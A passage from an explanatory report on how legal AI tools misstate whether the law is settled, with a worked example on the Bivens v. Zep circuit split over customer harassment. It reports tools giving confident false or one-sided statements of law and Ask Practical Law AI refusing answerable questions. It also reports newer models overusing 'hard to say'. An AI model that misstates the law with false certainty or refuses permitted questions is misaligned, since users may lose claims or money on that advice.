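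More often the source was real and the tool misread it. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that when a bank receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this does not count as the return of part of the money it lost. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* for the opposite rule. It also reported that the Tenth Circuit had found a federal sentencing statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected a defendant's argument that it was. Judgments in contested cases are especially easy to misread this way because judges usually set out the losing side's position before rejecting it, and may quote a law they are striking down. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck down the ban.

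The clearest example of a tool applying overruled authority came from abortion law. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) required courts to ask whether a restriction placed an "undue burden" on the right to an abortion. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and courts now ask only whether the restriction has a rational basis. Lexis+ AI still applied the undue burden standard, relying on a passage that described *Casey* in a different decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* itself was good law and had a favourable mark in LexisNexis's citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. The researchers obtained the Lexis+ AI answer in a trial run and left it out of their results. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake and cited three articles that all discuss the end of *Casey*, including one with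 "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, leaving out the citation removed the user's best clue that the stated rule was wrong.

A tool can also report one side of a dispute as the law. The researchers asked whether the law can stop a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. Ask Practical Law AI answered yes, citing an article that described a federal ban on such people possessing guns. It left out the article's explanation that the Fifth Circuit had held the ban unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi* (2023). The Supreme Court had by then agreed to review *Rahimi*, and it reversed the decision in June 2024,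 so the tool's answer soon became right. But a defence lawyer who relied on that answer in April 2024 would have missed both a binding decision in the client's favour and the pending appeal that could overturn it.

Legal AI tools have also described settled law as unsettled. When asked how strong a link an employee must prove between taking family or medical leave and being punished for it, Lexis+ AI replied that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled. It listed *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* alongside two decisions that applied a looser test. But *Lapham* was the Eleventh Circuit's own ruling, and the other two were older decisions of lower courts, so there was no remaining conflict. A system that finds disagreement between documents without ranking the courts that wrote them will report resolved disputes as open.

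False premises in users' questions were a smaller problem than the researchers had feared. In a trial run, Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's mistaken belief that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and added further false details. In the main test, however, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected such mistakes, and accuracy was higher on these 22 questions than on any other group. But these premises were plainly false. A user who assumes that an open question is settled makes a subtler mistake, which a tool may miss even if it can spot plainly false premises.

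Finally, a tool may decline to answer a question that has an answer. Ask Practical Law AI refused the great majority of the false-premise questions, while Lexis+ AI handled many of them. For example, when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that negligent government action can violate the right to due process, it explained that negligence is not enough and cited supporting cases. Ask Practical Law AI had far fewer documents to search, and gaps in its collection caused many of its refusals. A user who saw only the refusal could easily have concluded that the law was unclear.

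### Evidence from newer systems

LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the test, and the models underlying legal tools have become far stronger since 2024. The old percentages are therefore not reliable error rates for current products, but the same kinds of error still occur.

Hicks describes how Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, recently tested AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points the client did not need to give up. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested six mostly low-cost models, on minimal reasoning settings, with 1,670 multiple-choice questions from which the correct holding had been removed. The models picked a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time instead of choosing "none". Stronger models might do better. Demir also mentions a federal case from October 2026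 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### What the court records show

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Most of the cases involve self-represented litigants, but more than 800 involve lawyers. The United States is best covered because its court records are easiest to obtain. A barrister's separate list for the United Kingdom reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

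The database includes more than invented cases. When Demir cited it in October 2026, it listed 2,203 matters, and in 933 of them (about 42%) someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem given how few cases there are "all things considered". That is fair for invented citations, since courts receive millions of filings. The size of the recent fall is less certain, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions and the figures for recent quarters may grow. By October the database held 939 matters from before 2026, over 200 more than in the last days of 2025.

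The type of error may also be changing. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) observed that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. A lawyer in the case had written a reply brief largely with AI and had not checked it. The court ordered her to pay $2,500, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reported.

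In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, false descriptions of the law survived a correction. In January 2026 the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, made-up quotations and false statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had used AI to revise the brief, and filed a corrected version. In a July 2026 order, Will (2026) found that he had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. The new version still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* to show that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case about using corporate funds for personal benefit, but it doesn't contain that principle. The lawyer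 nevertheless insisted that his authorities "are real" and supported his arguments.

The lawyer's clients won the underlying dispute, but in November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm already required experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees, so the court did not hold it jointly responsible.

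Brinsa also describes a federal government lawyer who filed a pleading with invented quotations and misstated holdings. When the court demanded an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

Penalties for misstating the law vary widely. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs over "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In a federal case in Delaware, the judge only warned a lawyer who had filed erroneous AI-drafted arguments, noting that the lawyer understood how serious his conduct was (Choe-Groves, 2026).

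### Why citation checks miss false certainty

Courts and software companies have responded mainly by checking citations, which works well against invented cases. According to Hicks, a free lookup tool shows whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to learn whether it supports the point, and a citator can show whether a later court overturned it. Looking up *Perconti* would not have corrected the *Leiske* brief, because the case is real. Checking *Reynolds* in a citator would not have exposed the error in the abortion answer, because the overruled case was *Casey*.

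An answer that reports only one side of an open question can pass all three checks. The gift tax advice in *Williams v. Ely* would have passed with a citation to the Eighth Circuit's 1973 decision, which existed, supported the advice and was still good law. A person checking the citations one by one has no reason to look for decisions the answer omits, in this case the Tax Court's contrary decisions. Finding them takes a new search for authority on the other side.

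Public records probably undercount false certainty. Charlotin generally lists a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. A one-sided account of a circuit split would rarely qualify, because a judge who notices the omission will usually take it for ordinary advocacy.

Judges can also miss citations to nonexistent cases, which are much easier to notice than omitted authority. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce in which a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that apparently relied on such cases. An appeals court later vacated the order. Experts quoted in the article expect busy lower courts to overlook more such errors.

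Most legal advice never comes before a judge. People use it to decide whether to sign contracts, accept settlements or sue. Beverly Wood could challenge her lawyer's advice only because she found out that two points in her divorce settlement had been legally unsettled. If an assistant wrongly tells a tenant that the law is settled in the landlord's favour, the tenant may drop the claim, leaving no filing for anyone to check.

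## Finding out whether a question is settled

An assistant has to know whether the law is settled before it can describe it accurately. A careful lawyer finds out by research, in a fairly fixed order that an AI system can follow:

1. Fix the jurisdiction, the date and any missing facts.
2. Find the governing text.
3. Search separately for authority on each side.
4. Check that each authority is good law.
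5. Classify any doubt that remains.
6. Record what the search could not reach.

An assistant can stop searching early when a question is easy. For example, one look at the Constitution is enough to confirm the minimum age of a president. Harder questions may need dozens of searches, so developers would like an easier way to tell whether a question is settled from the model's own answers. Researchers have tried several such methods on contested legal material, and none is good enough to replace the search.

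### Jurisdiction, date and facts

An assistant should establish the jurisdiction first, because it determines which decisions are binding. In 2019, when the federal circuits were split over sexual orientation discrimination, federal law protected gay workers from dismissal in New York but not in Florida. The assistant can ask where the user works in one short question. If it doesn't, it may apply the law of whichever place its training covers best. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite evidence that models know more US law than law from other English-speaking countries, so a tenant in Dublin could receive an American rule.

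The assistant also needs to check two dates, which takes little effort. The first is the date of the events, because an older version of a statute may still govern an older dispute. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine models for errors about which version applies. The second is the last date the assistant's sources cover. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on 305 closed questions, and some of the hardest depended on rulings too recent for the models' training data.

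Missing facts are more difficult, because people without lawyers often don't know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes a survey in which US federal judges and court clerks reported that self-represented litigants omit material information and bury important facts in long narratives. Most legal benchmarks don't test for this problem, because their questions present the relevant facts already selected and ordered.

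Models often fail to notice missing information. In a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, which Lou and Shin cite, models silently assumed the omitted information and answered 41.1% of the time. The prompts were general rather than legal, but a tenant whose assistant does this could get confident advice that doesn't fit their lease. Training models to reason better may not solve the problem. Another 2025 study that Lou and Shin cite, by Kirichenko and colleagues, found that such training made models 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should. In their own small experiment, Lou and Shin added typos and descriptions of scenery to law exam questions, and accuracy generally fell. They did not remove any facts, so the experiment doesn't show how often current assistants overlook a legally decisive omission.

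### Telling a missing fact from an open question

An assistant can test whether it needs a missing fact by assuming each plausible value in turn and checking whether the law then gives one answer. In the 2019 example, if a worker didn't name a state, the assistant should have asked which one, because the law was settled in both New York and Florida but the answers differed. If the worker then named a state in a circuit that had not ruled, no further fact would have settled the question, and the assistant should have explained the split between circuits.

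If every plausible value of an unknown fact leads to the same result, the assistant needn't ask about it. If the law is settled for some values and open for others, the assistant should ask before describing the dispute, because the reply may show that the dispute doesn't affect this user. It should also be selective, because three unknown yes-or-no facts produce eight versions of a case and ten produce 1,024. When the user doesn't know or doesn't reply, the assistant can answer for the two or three likeliest versions and label each one.

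Some of these questions can come only after the assistant has read the governing text. For example, it may matter who owns the building only because a statute allows much less time to sue a city than a private landlord.

Vague standards need different treatment because more facts never turn them into firm rules. A user who asks whether a driver took reasonable care can add the car's speed, the weather and the fact that a passenger was bleeding, and each detail may strengthen one side without settling the question. Once the assistant has the main facts, asking for more only delays telling the user that a judge or jury will have to decide.

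### Searching for both sides

The governing text may be a statute, a regulation, a constitutional provision or a clause in the user's contract. Finding it usually takes a few lookups, including one for any section that defines its terms. An assistant that skips this step has to rely on a judge's paraphrase, which may describe wording that the legislature has since changed. The assistant may then report that a question is unsettled when the new wording has settled it.

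A model's own sense of what a disputed word means is not an adequate substitute for research. Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal court of appeals used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that a single response like this sidelines the competing readings in dispute. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that judges should be wary of a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no well-calibrated indication of when it is wrong.

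To search for each side, the assistant can write the question as two opposing statements, such as "the federal ban covers sexual orientation" and "the federal ban does not cover sexual orientation". It then looks for support for each statement as if it were working for that party. Dissents and later opinions that decline to follow a case are useful because they often cite authority that the other side would leave out. Searching both sides roughly doubles the search work and adds a good deal of reading. An assistant that searches only one side could give the same one-sided gift tax advice as the firm in *Williams v. Ely*.

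One-sided material can also change a model's conclusion. Suttle and Lillis gave twenty model set-ups the facts of fifteen cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They then prompted each model again with an argument for the side it had rejected. Large open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, changed their answers in 74% to 93% of trials. The large commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 7% to 19%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 55% to 66% of trials when the prompt also included its earlier answer. A legal assistant is in a similar position when its search returns only one side's cases or when its user keeps arguing.

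Searching for both sides can also produce false doubt, because a determined search will nearly always find something to cite for each. Before counting any authority, the assistant must rank it and check that later courts have not overruled it. This check requires at least one citator lookup per case, usually through a paid service. Skipping it leads to errors like the abortion answer that relied on *Casey*.

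### Classifying the result and recording the gaps

The pattern of results usually suggests whether the question is open and in what way.

| What the search finds | Likely classification | What to check before reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear text or a binding decision on the same point | Settled | Whether an amendment or later ruling has changed it |
| No decision on the point | First impression | Whether the search can find known cases on nearby points |
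| Courts of equal rank reaching opposite results | Conflict | Whether a higher court has resolved it, or one side binds the user's court |
| Many decisions applying one test with varying results | Vague standard | Whether a decided case closely matches the user's facts |
| A binding decision that a higher court has agreed to review | Authority under threat | Whether the higher court has now ruled |
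| Two statutes or treaties with incompatible demands | Colliding texts | Whether either one states which takes priority |

Classifying an unsettled question takes some judgment but little extra searching. An assistant that skips this step can report only that the law is unclear, which doesn't help a client decide whether to wait for a pending ruling or ask for a change to a contract.

A question of first impression is the hardest to confirm, because an empty result may only mean the search failed. The best evidence is a recent opinion in which a judge calls the point undecided. Without one, the assistant can test its search on a case it knows exists. If the search misses that case, finding no others is very weak evidence that none exist.

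The record of gaps should list the courts, dates and types of document that the assistant could not search. Common examples are trial-court orders that no database carries, treatises that require a subscription and sources in another language. Software can keep this list automatically with almost no extra work. Without it, neither the assistant nor the user can tell unsettled law from the model's own uncertainty.

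### Asking the same question twenty times

One might expect a model to answer an open question differently on different tries. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often this happens, using 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They excluded cases based on state law and very short or very long decisions. They used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data.

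The researchers put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 twenty times in the same wording. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its twenty answers did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. In a smaller test, o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. Small differences between the servers that run the models may be the cause, but the researchers could not confirm this from outside. A legal expert compared opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

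The stable answers matter more for detecting open questions. All 500 questions had divided a panel of judges, yet Claude 3.5 favoured the same party all twenty times on 447 of them. An assistant that treated a repeated answer as a sign of settled law would have been wrong about nearly nine in ten of these questions with Claude, and about half with Gemini. A model that leans slightly towards one party can give the same answer every time, even when the authorities are evenly divided.

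The 500 questions included no settled ones for comparison, but we can calculate the most that stability could show. If Claude 3.5 always gave stable answers on settled law, a stable answer would be certain for a settled question and 89.4% likely for an open one like these. That ratio is only 1.12 to 1, so a stable answer should hardly change anyone's view of whether the law is settled.

Instability also depended mostly on the model. If the law were the main cause, all three models should have been unstable on the same questions, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Even at 0.18, one model's score accounts for about 3% of the variation in another's. Still, all three models were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance. A changing answer is therefore a reason to search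 further, though a weak one.

Split decisions are an imperfect sample of unsettled law. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) cites work by Fischman showing that one cannot infer the share of easy appeals from dissent rates. Judges may accept the same rule but disagree about the facts of a case, and a split decision often settles the point for later cases in its circuit. The 500 questions are best understood as disputes that were open when the judges heard them.

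The closest repeat on newer models is by Suttle and Lillis, who took five of their fifteen cases from the same collection. Given only the facts and the legal issue, the large commercial models gave their usual answer 89% to 97% of the time. When both sides' arguments were included, reversing the order of the parties changed 11% to 18% of these models' results and 58% of one small model's. Reversing the order is therefore a tougher test than repeating the question, but most answers to these hard cases still stayed the same. If later models are steadier, repeated sampling will identify even fewer open questions.

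Rewording the question has a similar limit. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reanalysed a study in which Jonathan Choi tested GPT-4.1 on five contested appellate questions, each with 2,000 rephrasings. They estimated that the model's verdict changed on at most 3% of the rephrasings for two of the questions and on roughly 30% to 50% for two others.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly may be more useful for detecting its uncertainty, since a model that invents a detail may invent a different one next time. *Place Matters* (2025) compares hallucinations about the law of different places. It sampled each query ten times and recorded how often the most common response appeared, partly to help researchers detect hallucinations automatically.

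### Asking several models

A developer might instead ask several companies' models, but Arbel and Hoffman's main experiment gives good reason to be cautious about treating agreement between them as a sign that lawyers would agree. They hid a negotiated term in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that depended on it, and asked readers to choose the most likely outcome from four options. Lay people chose correctly 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six models 88% on average. The models' answers also varied much less than those of the human readers.

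The models agreed partly because they were usually right, but they also tended to make the same mistakes. In a larger test with 119 recent contracts, all six models missed the same five. If each had erred independently at the average rate of 13%, all six would have missed any given contract only about once in 200,000 times. On two of those five, they all chose the same wrong answer. A model-assisted review found that each of the five hidden clauses reversed a usual market or legal rule. One let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel of models does not provide independent verification.

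These contracts had a correct answer, the term the parties had signed, so the experiment does not directly test unsettled law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions come closer. Their three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, but with the court on only 46% to 54%. The models may have leaned the same way because their training was similar, or because the summaries unintentionally favoured one party. In either case, a user who saw two or three models agree would have had little reason to suspect that the judges had disagreed.

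Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. In the Colombian test, the fifteen models split on 205 of the 305 questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes most of the errors to differences in the models' abilities, so a split often shows only that some models are weaker. All fifteen missed a question about when criminal law begins to protect life, which the benchmark labels "contested doctrine". If the doctrine is contested, a marking scheme with one correct option could penalise a defensible answer.

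### Relying on confidence scores

Many systems can attach a probability to an answer, and a low one might indicate an open question. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in France in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*. The task was to decide whether a passage from a court decision applied a particular article of the Civil Code without citing it. Two legal experts labelled 1,015 pairs of passages and articles and disagreed on 339, which a third expert resolved.

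The researchers' best system, which combined four models, wrongly reported for 66 pairs that the court had applied the article. Two-thirds of these errors were on pairs that the experts had disputed, partly because disputed pairs made up more than half of the pairs where this error was possible. The error rate was 14.3% for disputed pairs and 8.4% for the rest.

The system's confidence did not fall to match. Its calibration error (lower is better) was 0.30 on disputed pairs and 0.15 on the others. In one decision, a court treated a copy of a credit agreement as only a "beginning of proof in writing", a phrase that also appears in article 1361. One expert thought the court had applied that article, while another thought the separate rules on consumer credit governed. The system gave the first expert's answer with 87% confidence, but the third expert agreed with the second.

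The models were mostly small or old, and the researchers deliberately collected pairs likely to mislead them. A single expert's tie-breaking vote also decided the answer key for each disputed pair, so some of the system's "errors" may be reasonable readings. That makes its high confidence more worrying for legal advice, because a user would have had no hint that experts disagreed.

### When models answer "hard to say"

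Newer models can make the opposite mistake. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) asked ten models to classify the outlook of 220 US Supreme Court opinions on fourteen questions, such as whether the judge put a law's text or its purpose first. For each question, the models could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three annotators with legal training answered the same questions.

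For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was answering "hard to say" when an annotator had taken a side. The other three, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, more often chose the opposite side from the annotator. All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers.

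This hesitation is therefore some evidence of human disagreement, unlike the confidence scores in the French study. The newer models may be better, or it may help to offer "hard to say" as an option, which the French yes-or-no task did not. The result concerns judges' philosophies, and the models might behave differently when asked what the law is. An assistant that reaches "hard to say" should search for both sides again, because passing the phrase straight to the user may create false doubt.

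## Handling precedents that conflict

When an assistant finds decisions that reach opposite results, the user may still have a clear answer, because the decisions may not really conflict or one of them may bind the user's court. The assistant should check both possibilities first. It should then determine which decision controls if both came from the same court, and whether each statement it relies on is a holding. It needs to weigh the two sides' reasons only if no authority binds the user's court. In every case, it should check whether a higher court is about to decide the question.

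A split over harassment by customers is a good test of this procedure. Dorothy Bivens was a sales representative for Zep. A customer she was visiting locked his office door and asked whether they could date. She declined and told her supervisor, who moved her to another team so she would not meet him again. Zep later dismissed her to cut costs, and she sued under Title VII, the federal statute against discrimination at work.

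Most federal courts of appeals hold an employer liable for a customer's harassment if the employer was negligent, meaning that it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to act promptly. In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, rejected that test in *Bivens v. Zep, Inc.* (Readler, 2025). Under its new test, the worker must show that the employer wanted the harassment to happen or was substantially certain that it would (Cargill, *The Sixth Circuit Made It Harder to Hold Employers Liable*).

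### Is the conflict real?

Two decisions conflict only if they answer the same legal question differently. Their results may differ because the facts differed, the courts applied different versions of a statute, or the cases were at different stages. Bivens lost at summary judgment, when a judge asks whether the evidence could persuade a jury. A decision that let a similar complaint go forward at the outset would not contradict the ruling against her, because at that stage the judge assumes the worker's allegations are true.

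The Congressional Research Service keeps lists of circuit splits. Its report *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) identifies 97 decisions from 2025 in which a court of appeals acknowledged one. In one of them, on who must prove that a plaintiff sued in the right district, the Sixth Circuit cited Seventh Circuit decisions on both sides. But the Seventh Circuit decisions interpreted different venue statutes, so they may be consistent. For another listed split, a later regulation has superseded one of the conflicting decisions.

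An assistant can check whether decisions actually conflict by summarizing each one in a sentence that states the question the court answered, the text it applied and the stage of the case. Any differences may explain why the results differ. Courts' own statements about whether a conflict exists are helpful but not conclusive. The Congressional Research Service notes that a dissenting judge may accuse the majority of creating a split that the majority denies.

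### Does either decision bind the user's court?

A federal judge in Detroit must apply *Bivens* because the Sixth Circuit covers Michigan, even if the judge finds other circuits more convincing. A federal judge in Denver must apply the negligence test from the Tenth Circuit's *Lockard v. Pizza Hut* (1998). An assistant that told a user in either city only that "the courts are split" would create false doubt about which rule applies there.

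The assistant also has to check that the decision is precedential. In fiscal year 2025 the twelve regional courts of appeals issued 24,318 opinions or orders on the merits and published 3,420 precedential opinions, about 14% as many. The rest are persuasive at most, as are rulings by other trial judges.

### Conflicts within one court

Federal courts of appeals usually sit in panels of three judges. Under a doctrine called the law of the circuit, the first published panel decision on a question generally binds later panels, so if two panel decisions conflict, the older one normally controls. A search tool that sorts results by newest first will list the older decision below the one that conflicts with it.

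The older decision is no longer binding if the Supreme Court, the full court of appeals (sitting "en banc") or Congress changes the rule. In *Ruppe v. Rubio*, a July 2026 case reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel overruled an earlier opinion of that court because it conflicted with a later Supreme Court decision.

The Seventh Circuit has conflicting decisions on harassment by non-employees. State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025) lists two of its cases, *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (2005) and *EEOC v. Costco* (2018), among the issues in *Bivens*. If the two cannot be reconciled, *Dunn* should control in Chicago. Before reporting that, an assistant should look for a passage in *Costco* that explains *Dunn*, because the *Costco* panel may have thought it was following *Dunn*.

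Other court systems have different rules. A California trial judge who faces conflicting published appellate decisions must choose between them. England's Court of Appeal generally follows its own past decisions but may choose between two that conflict. In India, a larger bench's decision prevails over a smaller bench's. Developers can write these rules down for each court their product covers, which is safer than relying on the model's training.

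### Is the statement a holding?

Cargill points out that Bivens would have lost under the negligence test too, because her supervisor acted as soon as she complained. But the Sixth Circuit decided the case on the new test, and a rule that a court relies on is a holding even if another rule would have produced the same result. A Detroit lawyer would therefore have a weak argument that the new test was unnecessary and so only dictum.

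The court also remarked that many of the other circuits' cases would probably have ended the same way under the intent test. The outcome of Bivens's case did not depend on that remark, so it is dictum. An assistant could cite it as an observation about the split but not as law.

### Weighing the two sides when nothing binds

In a circuit with no binding decision, the user needs each side's reasons. The Sixth Circuit started from agency law, the rules on when one person is legally responsible for another's acts. Title VII defines "employer" to include a company's agents, and the court reasoned that supervisors and coworkers can be agents but customers usually are not. It concluded that when a customer harasses an employee, the employer is liable only for its own intentional conduct. According to Bloomberg Government's *Employer Liability for Clients' Harassment Approaches High Court*, the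 Supreme Court's harassment precedents cover supervisors and coworkers but don't directly address anyone else.

Most circuits start from the employer's control over the workplace. In *Lockard*, the Tenth Circuit reasoned that the employer "ultimately controls the conditions of the work environment". Cargill notes that a shop can ban an abusive customer or change a supplier.

The Sixth Circuit traced the negligence rule for harassment by coworkers to an employer's control over its staff, so both sides treat control as relevant. They disagree about how much control an employer has over outsiders. Bivens was in a customer's office, where Zep had little control. A worker harassed by a customer at her employer's cash register has a better argument, and an assistant should point that out.

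The assistant should also describe the trend. The decisions listed for the six circuits that conflict with *Bivens* date from 1997 to 2013, so *Bivens* is the newest decision in the split, and it favours employers. Law360's *Dorothy Bivens, Petitioner v. ZEP, Inc* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, was trying to counter some courts' recent departures from the negligence standard.

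### Is a higher court about to decide?

*Resolving Circuit Splits* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts calling splits "far and away" the most important consideration in whether the Supreme Court takes a case. But the Court decided only 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, and all 97 splits on the Congressional Research Service's 2025 list were still unresolved when it was published. An assistant should therefore not suggest that a ruling is near unless the Court has agreed to hear a case on the issue.

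On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review *Bivens*, which leaves the decision in force without endorsing it. Parker Poe's *Supreme Court Declines Review of Third-Party Harassment Decision* (2026) notes that the Court has never directly addressed when employers are liable for the acts of non-employees. The Congressional Research Service still listed the split as open on 23 July 2026. An assistant answering in December should give that date and search for later developments.

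A pending case can matter even to a user whose circuit has a clear rule. In *E.E.V. v. Blanche* (2026), migrants had relied on Seventh Circuit precedent about when the 30 days for appealing a removal order began. The Supreme Court then rejected that reading in another case, which made their appeals late. The Seventh Circuit held that it could still consider a late appeal in such circumstances, but the Fifth Circuit does not allow extensions of this deadline. An assistant that knew of the pending case could have suggested a protective early filing, which might have avoided the problem.

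### Predicting state law

Federal courts also decide many disputes under state law, often because the parties come from different states. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), they have had to apply that law as the state's own courts would. If the state's highest court has never ruled on the question, the federal judge makes what lawyers call an "Erie guess", a prediction of what that court would decide.

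A federal judge predicting how a state's highest court would rule starts with that court's decisions on related points, including its dicta. The judge then follows the state's intermediate appellate courts, unless convincing evidence shows that the highest court would disagree. Respected treatises and decisions from other states can fill any remaining gaps. Federal trial judges must usually follow their court of appeals' prediction, but state judges need not. A later ruling by the state's highest court replaces the prediction.

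Most states also let a federal court refer the question to their highest court, a step called certification. In *Swindol v. Aurora Flight Sciences* (2015), an employer had fired a man for keeping a gun in his locked truck in the company car park, although a Mississippi statute barred employers from forbidding this. The Fifth Circuit asked the Mississippi Supreme Court whether he could sue for wrongful dismissal, and in 2016 that court ruled that he could.

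An assistant should label a federal decision on state law as a prediction and search for later state rulings. It should also ask which court will hear the case, because a state trial judge may have to follow an intermediate state court even if the federal court of appeals has predicted the opposite.

### One question, three users

Cargill imagines a cashier whose customer makes lewd comments while she rings up his items. She tells her manager, who says not to worry because customers often don't return. The next week the same man does it again. She asks whether her employer is liable under Title VII.

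In Detroit, the assistant should tell her that the federal claim will probably fail because her employer was not substantially certain that he would return. It should cite *Bivens* as the reason and add that most circuits disagree, which matters only if she can afford an appeal. It could suggest reporting every incident in writing, since each report makes the next incident harder to call unexpected. The assistant should separately research Michigan's Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act, under which Bivens also sued. If a lawyer files the federal claim anyway, the lawyer must cite *Bivens* under the duty to disclose adverse authority.

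In Denver the same facts give her a good claim, because the manager knew about the first incident and did nothing.

The Third Circuit, which covers Philadelphia, is not listed on either side of the split. It may still have ruled on the question, so the assistant should search its published opinions. The search should also cover Sophia O'Neill's case, which Bloomberg Government reported on alongside *Bivens*. O'Neill, a teaching assistant at the University of Pennsylvania, says that a student harassed her.

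If the search finds nothing binding, the assistant should tell the user that the question is open in her circuit, then explain both tests and how her facts fit each. It can add that negligence is the more likely choice, since most circuits and the EEOC support it. However, the EEOC's view does not control the courts. Thompson Coburn's *Why the Sixth Circuit Won't Lose Any Sleep* describes how the Sixth Circuit made this point.

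A travelling sales representative might have a choice of court, though a cashier rarely does. Title VII allows a suit anywhere in the state where the discrimination took place, in the district where the employer keeps the relevant employment records, or in the district where the employee would have worked if not for the discrimination. If a client harassed the representative in Ohio and her employer keeps its records in Denver, she could choose between the intent test in Ohio and the negligence test in Denver. The assistant should tell her that Denver looks better on this point.

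The assistant should also warn her that the employer can ask the judge to transfer the case to Ohio for convenience. After a transfer, federal courts generally apply their own circuit's reading of federal law, so *Bivens* could still govern her case. She may also have to prove that she sued in a proper district. The Sixth Circuit puts that burden on the plaintiff, while the Third puts it on the defendant.

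All of these users must go to the EEOC before suing, and they then have 90 days to sue after it notifies them of their right to do so. The First and Eighth Circuits disagree about whether an email that only links to the notice starts the 90 days. Counting from the first email is safe everywhere.

### Why counting decisions misleads

The Congressional Research Service's list for *Bivens* shows six circuits in conflict with the Sixth and only the Seventh in agreement. That count is irrelevant in Detroit, where the minority rule binds the court. The list omits the Fourth Circuit, which adopted the negligence test in *Freeman v. Dal-Tile* (2014), because the Service includes only the conflicting decisions that an opinion itself identifies. An assistant relying on the list could wrongly tell a user in Virginia that the question is open there. The list also counts the Seventh Circuit as supporting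 the minority rule, despite the conflict within that circuit.

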